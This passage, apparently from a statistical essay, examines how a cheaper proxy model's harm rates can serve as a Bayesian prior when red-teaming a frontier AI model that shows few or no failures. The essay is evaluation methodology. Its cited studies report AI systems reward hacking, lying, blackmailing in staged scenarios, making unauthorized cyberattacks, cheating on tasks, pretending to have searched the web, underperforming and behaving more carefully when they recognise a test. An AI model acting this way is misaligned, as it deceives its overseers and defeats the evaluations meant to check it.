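$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}<\frac{1}{200}+\frac{2}{100}=0.025,$$

which holds for every true rate below about 2.4%. The "proxy" contains no information about the frontier model. All it does is multiply each estimate by two thirds, which understates the harm rate by a third on average. Yet if θ is 1%, the typical error (the square root of the MSE) falls from 0.70 to 0.58 percentage points.

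This happens because a single failure in 200 trials gives an estimate of 0.5%, far above most of the rates in question. The largest errors are therefore overestimates, and anything that lowers the estimates reduces them. When θ is below 0.5%, even a tester who runs no trials and reports zero has a lower squared error than one who runs 200 and reports the observed rate.

For a safety claim, the more useful criterion is *coverage*, the share of repeated tests in which the reported upper limit is at or above the true rate. The table shows results over many repetitions of 200 trials on a frontier model with a harm rate of 1%, five times its proxy's 0.2%. The limits use the Jeffreys baseline, and the errors are those of the log-odds posterior mean.

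| τ | Typical error | 95% limit after no failures | Share of tests whose limit reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 points | 0.95% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.54 points | 0.79% | 87% |
| 300 | 0.56 points | 0.64% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 points | 0.46% | 5% |

At τ = 1,000, borrowing from the proxy still gives a slightly lower squared error than ignoring it, but the nominal 95% upper limit is too low in 95% of tests. The classical upper limit would be high enough in every test, because it is 1.49% even when no trial fails.

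Checking coverage also reveals the problem with a proxy that always predicts zero. At a true rate of 0.8%, adding this proxy with τ = 100 lowers the typical error from 0.63 to 0.50 percentage points, but it also lowers coverage from 100% to 80%.

*AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* proposes choosing the largest weight at which the intervals keep their intended coverage. Coverage is again hard to estimate. The paper resamples the real data and treats the estimate from that data as the truth. If no trial failed, the estimated rate is zero and no resample contains a failure. Any upper limit covers zero, so the rule would allow an infinite weight. Testers can avoid this by simulating data from rates they consider possible instead of resampling. For example, they could decide before the frontier trials that the upper limit's coverage must stay close to its intended level even if the frontier model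 is five times as harmful as the proxy. In the table's example, coverage starts to drop at a τ of about 280, so 100 would be acceptable and 300 would not.

Another option is the *log score*, which gives a penalty of −log θ̂ when a trial is harmful and −log(1 − θ̂) when it is harmless. Predicting zero incurs an infinite penalty as soon as one failure occurs, so no average over possible outcomes can favour the useless proxy. The log score is still lopsided at low rates, though less so than squared error. It penalises an estimate ten times too high about five times as much as one ten times too low, whereas squared error penalises it 100 times as much. A tester who considers underestimates worse should therefore also check coverage.

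### Prior weights in AI evaluation

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested different weights on real AI results in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They used at most 31 scored answers to predict how often an AI system would succeed on a benchmark. Their prior was a Beta distribution whose mean came from about 17.7 million public responses on other benchmarks. The mean was the same model's average if they had enough results for that model, and the average over all models otherwise.

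They compared weights on 79 pairs of a system and a benchmark, drawing the scored answers in eight different random orders. The measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, with lower scores better. The overall score is a weighted average over budgets from 0 to 31 answers:

| Prior mean | Prior weight | Overall score | Score with 31 answers |
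|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | 0.5 | 0.2082 | 0.1744 |
| Borrowed | 1 | 0.2024 | 0.1743 |
| Borrowed | 2 | 0.2003 | 0.1742 |
| Borrowed | 8 | 0.2094 | 0.1759 |
| Borrowed | 32 | 0.2288 | 0.1919 |
| Always 0.5 | 2 | 0.1996 | 0.1742 |

Among the borrowed priors, a weight of 2 did best and a weight of 32 did clearly worst. The borrowed mean did no better overall than a constant 0.5, probably in part because 46 of the 79 pairs used the average over all models, which was close to 0.5.

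The formula for τ\* explains why such a small weight worked. With no scored answers, the borrowed prior's Brier score was 0.253, which is the average of θ(1 − θ) plus the average squared gap between the borrowed mean and the true rate. The score with 31 answers implies that θ(1 − θ) averaged about 0.169. That leaves 0.084 for the squared gap, so the typical gap was about 29 percentage points. Dividing 0.169 by 0.084 gives a best weight of 2.0.

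This doesn't make 2 a good weight for rare harms. If both rates are below 1%, they differ by less than one percentage point, and the best weight will usually be in the hundreds or more. Ergun and colleagues did not check the coverage of their intervals. They also reused the 79 pairs while developing the method, so the comparison is exploratory.

The skin-disease example in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* also favoured a small weight. GPT-4o diagnosed about 60% of cases correctly from descriptions of symptoms. Giving its diagnoses the combined weight of one extra case made a classifier trained on 58 labelled cases about 5% more accurate. Weights above 10 made the classifier less accurate. Here too, the outcomes were common and the outside predictions were often wrong.

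### Priors elicited from language models

Some statisticians skip the proxy's trials and ask a language model for the prior. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, an audit from November 2026, tested this for small regressions. The model received a description of a dataset and returned a prior mean and standard deviation for each coefficient. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the priors for five of the six main benchmarks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for all six. The audit compared the results with those from the best conventional prior centred on zero, usually over 100 random splits of each dataset.

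A model may remember a famous dataset, so the audit included New York house sales from May and June 2026, after both models' training data ended. When the audit repeated the elicitation without variable names, Claude gave every coefficient a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Any benefit from its priors therefore came from what it associated with the names.

The priors helped most on the New York sales. With 20 sales to learn from, they reduced prediction error by 5.8%. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. The priors also gave small gains on a diabetes dataset and on a partly simulated version of California house prices. On the real California prices, Claude's prior had an average error about 25% higher than the best conventional prior's, but this was due to a few extreme houses, and Claude's prior had the lower error without them. On a breast cancer dataset,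 Claude's prior helped but Gemini's did harm.

The audit then used selection rules written in advance to find 18 outside problems. With 20 observations each, the elicited priors clearly reduced the error on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight they changed it by less than 4% in either direction, and on the other four they increased it by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated, so the model had little useful information.

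The elicited standard deviations did not reliably show how much weight the priors deserved, so the audit tried setting the weight from the data. It chose the prior width that makes the observed data most probable, which gives less weight to a prior far from the data. In a stress test with random true coefficients, this method cut the harm from a wrong prior about fourfold, measured against a conventional prior with a variance of one. However, it raised the error by 0.5% to 2.5% on the three benchmarks where the elicited prior was good. Mixing the elicited prior with a vaguer one was even safer.

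The same technique doesn't work for a zero-failure result. With q = 0.2%, the probability of 200 clean trials is 99.8% as τ approaches zero and 67% as τ goes to infinity, so the method would give the proxy no weight on the basis of a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

The audit found that errors in the elicited means had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the prompt and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and treating the answers as independent made the prior far too confident. The answers were guesses about coefficients, and errors in measured failure rates might be less similar. Still, a tester who averages the rates of five proxies should not multiply τ by five without evidence that the proxies differ from the frontier model in unrelated ways.

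## How well one model's failure rates predict another's

The best prior weight depends on the gap between the proxy's harm rate and the frontier model's, and a tester who sees no failures learns very little about that gap. With a proxy rate of 0.2%, a tester should expect only 0.4 failures in 200 frontier trials even if the two rates are identical. Testers therefore have to estimate the gap from pairs of models with measured harm rates.

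### What the proxy has to get right

A proxy is *calibrated for the target* if the frontier trials to which it assigns probability q really do fail at rate q. Write X for a prompt, q(X) for the probability that the proxy assigns to it, and Y = 1 for a harmful output from the frontier model. The condition is

$$P\big(Y=1\mid q(X)=q\big)=q$$

for every value of q that the proxy assigns.

This requirement is stricter when the predictions are more fine-grained. If the proxy supplies one rate for all prompts, only the overall average has to match θ. If it supplies a rate for each category, each category's rate has to match, although categories with the same q only have to match on their combined rate. If it supplies a probability for each prompt, the prompts that share a probability have to fail at that rate. An estimate for a single category needs one correct average, and the regression with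 five harm categories needs five. Neither needs probabilities for individual prompts, which matter mainly to methods that use a cheap model to choose which prompts to run.

A proxy model can match the frontier model's average failure rate and still be far off in individual categories. Suppose the proxy fails on 1% of malware prompts and 0.1% of poison prompts, while the frontier model fails on 0.1% of malware prompts and 1% of poison prompts. With equal numbers of prompts in the two categories, both models average 0.55%, even though the proxy's rate is off by a factor of ten in each. If the tester then switches to a set where 90% of the prompts are about poisons, the proxy's rates give an estimate of 0.19%, but the frontier model's actual failure rate is 0.91%.

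A proxy model can rank the harm categories correctly and still get every rate wrong. The proxy rates in the earlier example were 4%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Suppose the frontier model's rates are exactly a tenth of these, so that every proxy rate is ten times too high. The proxy still ranks the categories perfectly. The Pearson correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is exactly 1, because dividing every rate by ten doesn't change the correlation.

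Correlation is also insensitive to errors in the rarest category. If the proxy's rates exactly match the frontier model's in the first four categories, but the frontier model's true rate for poisons is 1% instead of 0.1%, the correlation is still 0.97. Correlation can also be very low when the proxy's rates are close to the frontier model's. Proxy rates of 0.19%, 0.20% and 0.21% have a correlation of −1 with frontier rates of 0.21%, 0.20% and 0.19%, though no rate is off by more than about 10%.

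### Twelve models on nine evaluations

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied whether language models can predict their own behaviour. For comparison, they predicted each model's behaviour without using that model, by averaging the measured behaviour of the others. That average is a proxy in the sense used here, although a single cheap model would usually be a noisier proxy.

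They tested twelve model entries from six companies. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. Every evaluation had several conditions, such as exam subjects or customer-service tasks, and the correlation shows how well the other models' average tracked a model's rates across those conditions:

| Behaviour | Conditions | Correlation |
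|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: picking a wrong exam answer because it earns more points | 23 | 0.89 |
| Knowledge: answering exam questions correctly | 23 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 9 | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy: dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 23 | 0.67 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 | 0.46 |
| Handing an airline customer over to a human | 7 | 0.38 |
| Demographic bias in yes-or-no decisions | 33 | 0.31 |
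| Blackmail, leaking and letting someone die, in staged scenarios | 24 | 0.30 |
| Breaking an airline's booking policy | 7 | −0.09 |

The average over all pairs of a model and an evaluation was 0.53.

Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain sampling noise. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the highest correlation that the noise allows, c, and use it to calculate a *model-specific share*,

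$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2,$$

where r is the correlation with the other models' average. This is the part of the reliably measurable variation between conditions that the other models don't explain. It was about 4% for knowledge and 10% for reward hacking, against 62% for using forbidden tools and 97% for the airline policy. For knowledge, r was 0.83 and a share of 4% implies a ceiling of roughly 0.85, so the other models' average was about as good as any prediction could have been.

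The 97% airline result rests on only seven conditions per model, and the correlation was 0.32 on the separate conditions that Blandfort and Pawar used for tuning, so the result is less decisive than it looks. The conditions in the reward-hacking result are exam subjects, and a model may be more likely to reward-hack in subjects where it is less sure of the answer. Since models largely agree on which subjects are hard, the 0.89 may partly reflect shared difficulty. An agent that tampers with its own test scores would not share that difficulty with other agents.

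The calibration results are much worse than the correlations. The other models' average missed a model's rate by 18 percentage points on average. Its mean signed error was only −1 point, which looks reassuring but is nearly forced by arithmetic. If each of m models is predicted by the average of the others, the errors cancel exactly:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}y_j-y_i\right)=0.$$

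Every model could be badly miscalibrated for every other and this total would still be zero. (It isn't exactly zero in the study because the average leaves out other versions of the same model, and some results dropped out.)

The staged scenarios show how inaccurate a proxy can be. Five of the twelve entries never misbehaved in 20 runs of each of the 24 scenarios: both versions of Claude Sonnet 5, both versions of GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. The other seven misbehaved in roughly a third of runs on average. A model with 480 clean runs has a rate below 0.62% on these scenarios, with 95% confidence, so a proxy built from the seven would have overestimated that rate by a factor of more than 50. GPT-5.4 nano would have been a far better proxy for GPT-5.5, despite its size. But seeing no failures in either model doesn't establish that one's rate accurately predicts the other's,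 because their true rates could both be below 0.62% and still differ by any factor.

Blandfort and Pawar left these five cases out of the correlations, along with four others in which a model never failed, because failure rates that are all zero can't be ranked. Eight of the nine cases involved frontier models. Blandfort and Pawar also caution that the frontier models may have recognized the scenarios as tests.

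The study supports using the proxy's measured rate rather than its forecast. When models predicted how often they would do something, given only a description of the situation, the correlation with their actual behaviour was 0.04. Showing them the exact test items raised it to 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 0.3 when given a record of the target's rates on other conditions. All of these are well below the 0.53 from using other models' measured rates. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

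### Small and large models outside safety

The evidence that small models can help predict large ones is strongest for knowledge tests. When a frontier model was the target, the average explained almost all of the measurable variation between exam subjects, even though six of the ten entries available for it were small or mid-sized. Across the whole set of evaluations, the mean correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.71 for the six frontier entries and averaged 0.54 for the small ones. So large models weren't obviously harder to predict, although the averages for different models cover slightly different evaluations.

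The level of performance carries over less well. The typical gap in the benchmark study by Ergun and colleagues was 29 percentage points. *Generalized Correctness Models* found no advantage when a model predicts its own correctness, which also fits the idea that difficulty is largely a property of the question.

Harm rates probably have less structure in common across models than capabilities do. A hard chemistry question is hard for most models, but whether a model refuses a dangerous one depends on what its developer trained it to refuse. If a proxy model predicts the target model's capabilities well, that is therefore weak evidence that its harm rates will match the target's. The evidence is stronger where the harm requires skill, since a small model may fail to write working malware for the same reason it does poorly on ordinary programming tests.

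### One release as a proxy for the next

The best evidence about rare failures comes from OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT traffic, first for GPT-5.2 and then for its successor. They also replayed old conversations, with GPT-5.4 writing the final reply, to forecast the successor's rates. Eight of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

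| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

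The GPT-5.2 column matters most to a tester with a proxy, because it shows how well one model's measured rates predict another's. GPT-5.2's rate was within a factor of 1.5 of GPT-5.4's in about half of the 20 categories. The largest gap, for extremism, was about fivefold. The correlation between the two models' log rates is 0.87. Here the rates were similar in overall level as well as in their pattern across categories, since the typical rate rose by only about 16%.

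The root-mean-square gap between the two models' log rates in these figures is 0.76, or a factor of about 2.1. A Beta prior with that spread around a rate of 0.2% has a weight τ of about 1,100. This is close to the 1,200 derived earlier from the belief that a frontier model's odds of failure are probably between a quarter and four times the proxy's. That belief was about right for consecutive releases from one developer, measured on ordinary traffic.

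Predicting one model's failure rate from another's would be riskier for the rarest harms. Williams and colleagues also report the changes in nine categories of disallowed content over three successive upgrades, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median change was again about 1.5-fold. But extremism, the rarest of the nine before each upgrade, changed most each time. Its rate rose 18-fold, then fell 2.5-fold, then rose more than fivefold. Some of this must be sampling noise, because GPT-5's rate was about one case in a million conversations. A tester with only the measured rates can't separate the noise from real change, and gets a poor prediction either way.

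### When replaying conversations helped

Replay runs the frontier model itself rather than a proxy, but comparing it with a predecessor's rate shows when that rate is good enough. Replay was more accurate than the predecessor's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9, since assuming no change is hard to beat when rates change little. However, a tester doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

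Which method does better on average also depends heavily on common misbehaviour, because Williams and colleagues scored the forecasts with a version of the log score in which errors about frequent categories count more. Replay's deficit on fabricated facts, the most frequent category, was larger than its overall deficit, so it would have come out ahead without that category. Among the ten categories in which GPT-5.4's rate ended up below 20 per 100,000, replay had the better score in eight, compared with three of the ten more common ones. This split was chosen after seeing the results, so I would not put too much weight on it, but it suggests that new trials of the frontier model are most valuable for rarer harms.

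Replay did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The replay forecast was 21 times too low, while GPT-5.2's rate, used as a forecast, was only about three times too low. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which removes any difference in the prompts. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

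If a tester runs the cheaper proxy model without the tools or system prompt that the frontier model has, part of the gap between their rates will come from the difference in setup. Forecast error also depends on the prompts. It averaged 2.44-fold with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT traffic. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week for the same model. The median variation was larger than the median change between adjacent releases, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of it.

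### Models that recognize tests

Replay did very well at predicting evaluation awareness, in which a model's reasoning includes the thought that it is being tested. It predicted 2.7 cases per 100,000 against an actual 2.2, while GPT-5.2's rate was 10.3. For red-teaming, it matters more how easily a model can tell tests from real use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 conversations from real traffic, replay and conventional evaluations, and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of the conventional ones, depending on the evaluation.

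Recognizing a test doesn't by itself change a model's behaviour. But in the conventional alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Suppose the frontier model detects red-team prompts and behaves more carefully on them, while the proxy does not detect them. The proxy's harm rate may then be too high for the frontier model's tests but about right for its behaviour in use. The reverse is also possible, and more trials would not reveal either problem. A proxy's calibration on test prompts is evidence about the harm rate for those prompts, and extending it to real use requires a further assumption about how both models respond to being tested.

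### Models from different developers

OpenAI's comparison covers close relatives. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, allows comparisons between developers. It includes the share of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that obtain help with chemical or biological weapons, and the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra can be compared with those for GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The table also uses the earlier formula for the best prior weight, τ\*, to show how many trials of Astra each of the others would be worth as a proxy:

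| Test | Astra | Sol | Sol's worth in trials | Neon | Neon's worth in trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse | 1.4% | 2.3% | 170 | 5.7% | 7 |
| Biological misuse | 2.9% | 3.3% | 1,760 | 6.2% | 26 |
| Cheating | 0.8% | 1.1% | 880 | 8.0% | 1.5 |

The values for Sol are only orders of magnitude, because they treat the published rates as exact and the gaps are so small that rounding matters. The difference between the two proxies is still clear. Sol's rates are 1.1 to 1.6 times Astra's, and the three tests rank in the same order for both models. Neon's rates are 2 to 10 times Astra's, and cheating is more common than either kind of jailbreak for Neon but rarer than both for Astra.

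Shifting the log-odds of every failure rate by the same amount would therefore predict Astra's rates reasonably well from Sol's but poorly from Neon's. If a tester fitted the shift for Neon on biological misuse, where Astra fails most often, the predicted rate for cheating would be about 3.8%, more than four times Astra's actual rate.

Models from the same developer can have very different failure rates. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times Neon's rate. By the same formula, Flash would count as about a quarter of one trial as a proxy for Neon. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs, which is also well above Neon's rate.

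Two models can have nearly the same average cheating rate but cheat in different situations, in which case one model's results would poorly predict the other's on a new set of tasks. Gray Swan's published cheating rate, for example, is the mean over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as Astra.

In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, held in November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts to attack anonymous models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least, a 38-fold difference. Attackers adapt to the answers they get, so these attempts are not a fixed set of prompts. Still, the range is so wide that a tester can assume little about a model's rate just because another model has been through the same competition.

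Newer models aren't always safer than their predecessors. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026), models had to complete a simulated cybersecurity evaluation, and GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the rates measure what the models attempt, and a released version might behave differently. Still, using either earlier model's rate to predict GPT-6 Astra's would have underestimated how often it attempted these attacks.

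Comparisons like these also depend on the judge being equally accurate for both models. The AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. If the monitor caught 90% of one model's cheating and 45% of another's, the first model's measured rate would be twice the second's even if their true rates were the same.

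### How rare the measured harms were

Most of this evidence concerns failures that are far too common to count as rare harms. Correlational studies tend to exclude rare failures by design. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, drop a model's results on an evaluation when less than half of the measured variation between conditions is real. Suppose a frontier model's true rates in the five harm categories are a tenth of the example proxy's, so they range from 0.4% for fraud to 0.01% for poisons. With 100 trials per category, only about 11% of the variation in the measured rates would be real. Raising that share to half would take about 780 trials per category, and the tester would still expect to see no poisons failures.

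GPT-5.4's rates in the study by Williams and colleagues reach the relevant range, from about 1 in 310 replies for fabricated facts to 1 in 45,000 for evaluation awareness. OpenAI says the method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, and catastrophic misuse could easily be rarer. The conversations also came from ordinary users, most of whom weren't trying to break the model. Rates that differ by a factor of two between releases in that traffic could differ by much more under attack. Gray Swan's tests use real attacks, but the rates are mostly above 1%.

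A developer could fill this gap with models it already has. It could take a previous frontier model and the cheaper model from the same generation, run both on the same red-team prompts, and measure the ratio of their harm rates. The variance of the log ratio is roughly

$$\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2},$$

where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of failures. Estimating the ratio to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence, takes about 16 failures from each model. At a harm rate of 0.1%, that means 16,000 trials of each. One such pair would give a single ratio, and a tester needs to know how much the ratio varies from one generation to the next, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement for several generations before it could say how far to trust the next proxy.

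## What happens when the proxy is wrong for the frontier model

Even several generations of past measurements can't guarantee that the next proxy will be good. Its harm rate may be too high or too low for the frontier model, depending on the cause of the error. Errors that make the rate too low are more dangerous, and red-team trials are less likely to expose them.

### Causes of error

Some harms require skill, and q will be too low if only the frontier model has that skill. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested models in an environment where they could exploit flaws in the scoring, and found that exploitation appeared only above a sharp threshold in model size. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were above the threshold and had exploit rates of 45% to 50%. A proxy below the threshold would have given a rate of about zero.

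Smaller models don't always have lower harm rates, though. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared 11 models in three training environments. Harmful exploitation tended to decrease with model size in a simulated therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) but increase with size in the other two, which involved advice and political questions (0.81 and 0.72). *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents did less reward hacking than weaker ones.

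An agent can also look safe because it never finishes its tasks. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, and two configurations of proprietary models had harm rates near zero, partly because many runs never finished, on harmless versions of the tasks as well as harmful ones. A tester can check a proxy the same way by giving it harmless tasks that need the same skill. If the proxy can't do those, its low harm rate shouldn't be used as q.

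Differences in safety training can push q either way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, put AI agents in 35 simulated workplace scenarios. In each one, the agent comes across a threat, such as a planned shutdown, and an opportunity to gain from misconduct. They ran every scenario 25 times per model, then repeated the test without the threat or without the opportunity. Below, the cheaper or older model of each pair acts as the proxy, and each cell has its misconduct rate followed by the target's:

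| Proxy → target | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 18.5% → 12.5% | 5.0% → 2.3% | 20.2% → 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.6% → 62.1% | 14.1% → 34.9% | 35.1% → 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 12.5% → 4.2% | 2.3% → 3.8% | 8.9% → 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% → 0.2% | 0.7% → 0.4% | 1.9% → 0.4% |

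Zhang and colleagues conclude from the GPT-5.4 models that smaller models in a family are more susceptible. Their Gemini results don't fit this very well. Flash's rate nearly matches Pro's when there is only an opportunity, but is 2.5 times too low when there is only a threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate is more than 30 times too high for its successor in the main test, although the successor's 0.2% comes from only about two of 875 runs. The proxy's rate was too high in most of these comparisons, but a tester couldn't have known in advance which would be exceptions.

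*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) likewise found no general correlation between safety and model size. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, while larger Llama and Qwen models were less safe. Using a proxy from the same developer helps somewhat, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance were more stable within model families than across them, even over several generations. But a change in training can make closely related models behave differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

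The choice of prompts can make two equally safe models show different harm rates. If red-teamers refine their prompts until the proxy fails, the prompts will target the proxy's particular weaknesses, and q will be too high for the frontier model. If they refine them against an earlier frontier model, the prompts may work better against the new model than against the proxy, making q too low. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) measured this effect in language tests. Questions selected to defeat one model were especially hard for models built on the same base, and the ranking of models changed as the model used to select the questions got stronger. Drawing the prompts before running either model avoids this problem.

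### Errors that both models share

Larger and newer models are better at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models with 2 billion parameters or fewer performed close to chance.

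Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which stated awareness of a test had little effect on open reasoning models, and another in which it raised refusal rates for Kimi K2.5. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that models told about an evaluation distorted information less and took fewer risky paths, but also underperformed slightly more. In a test of dangerous skills, underperformance would also make a model look safer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

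If only the frontier model recognizes the tests and behaves better on them, a tester who lowers the proxy's rates to match the frontier model's trials could underestimate harm rates in real use. If both models behave better on tests, their rates may agree closely and both be too low.

Judges can cause the same kind of false agreement. Suppose a judge catches a fifth of harmful outputs and never raises a false alarm. If both models have a true harm rate of 0.05%, both have a measured rate of 0.01%. The proxy is then perfectly calibrated for what the judge reports, and the estimate is still five times too low. *Catching One in Five* recommends correcting measured rates with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

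$$\theta=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where r is the measured rate. If r is zero, a tester can put its upper limit through the same formula. Three hundred trials without a reported failure give a 95% limit of 0.99% on the measured rate. With this judge, the limit on the true rate is five times higher, about 5%.

The tester first has to know how much the judge misses. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests AI judges on human-rights violations, found that three of them missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. For one, misses outnumbered false alarms by up to 20 to 1. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the opposite problem in jailbreak tests. An automatic judge had flagged 6,642 outputs as harmful, and human labellers agreed on only 1,437. The labellers skipped unflagged outputs because almost all would have been harmless, so the study can't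 show how many harmful outputs the judge missed. A tester can find this out with less work than labelling unflagged outputs by mixing known harmful outputs into the set and counting how many the judge catches.

The tester has to measure the judge's accuracy separately for the proxy and the frontier model. Chouldechova and colleagues report that two judges often scored Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake with other models.

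A frontier model can also fail in a way that no earlier model did, in which case every proxy's rate is too low. The calculator hacking that OpenAI later under-forecast 21-fold first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a tester using GPT-5 as the proxy would have had no rate for it and probably no category for it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. But that audit used outputs from the new model, and a proxy is meant to reduce how many of those a tester needs.

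### Why a rate that is too low does more damage

In this example, a frontier model has a true harm rate of 0.1% and has passed 300 trials without a failure. One tester uses a proxy with a harm rate of 1% and another uses a proxy with a rate of 0.01%, so both proxies are off by a factor of ten. Both testers count the proxy as 10,000 trials and use the Jeffreys baseline. The first tester gets a 95% upper limit of 1.14% on the frontier model's harm rate, and the second gets 0.038%.

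The first tester's limit is 11 times the true rate. The limit is still valid, but because of it the developer may delay the release, pay for more trials or add safeguards that also block harmless requests. The error is fairly easy to notice, since a model with a 1% rate would produce no harmful responses in 300 trials only 5% of the time.

The second tester's limit is below the true rate, but nothing in the results gives the tester a reason to run more trials. The frontier model would have to fail at least five times in 300 trials to raise the limit to 0.1%, and at the true rate this happens less than once in 50,000 repetitions.

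The low proxy also makes the estimate look more precise. The posterior variance is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid\text{data})\approx\frac{\hat\theta}{n+\tau},$$

where θ̂ is the posterior mean. A lower estimate therefore comes with a narrower interval, whether or not it is right. Here the second tester's standard deviation is about an eighth of the first's. It is larger relative to the estimate, but a release rule usually sets an absolute limit on the harm rate.

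At a proxy rate of 0.01%, the earlier belief that the two models' odds of failure are within a factor of four gives a τ of about 24,000, so a τ of 10,000 is not extreme by comparison. The same belief gave a τ of about 1,200 at a proxy rate of 0.2%.

### Why the trials rarely expose it

A *prior–data conflict*, as defined in *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019), occurs when the prior puts most of its probability where the data suggest the true value doesn't lie. The usual test is the prior predictive check, which George Box proposed in 1980. It calculates the probability, according to the prior, of a result at least as unlikely as the observed one. By default, the software package *bayprior* (2026) reports a conflict when this probability is below 5%. In its example, 18 of 40 patients responded to a treatment, the check gave 50%, and the researchers kept their prior.

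With a proxy rate of 0.01% and τ = 100, the log-odds prior is Beta(0.01, 99.99), which gives 300 trials without a failure a probability of

$$\frac{B(0.01,\,399.99)}{B(0.01,\,99.99)}\approx\left(\frac{100}{400}\right)^{0.01}=98.6\%,$$

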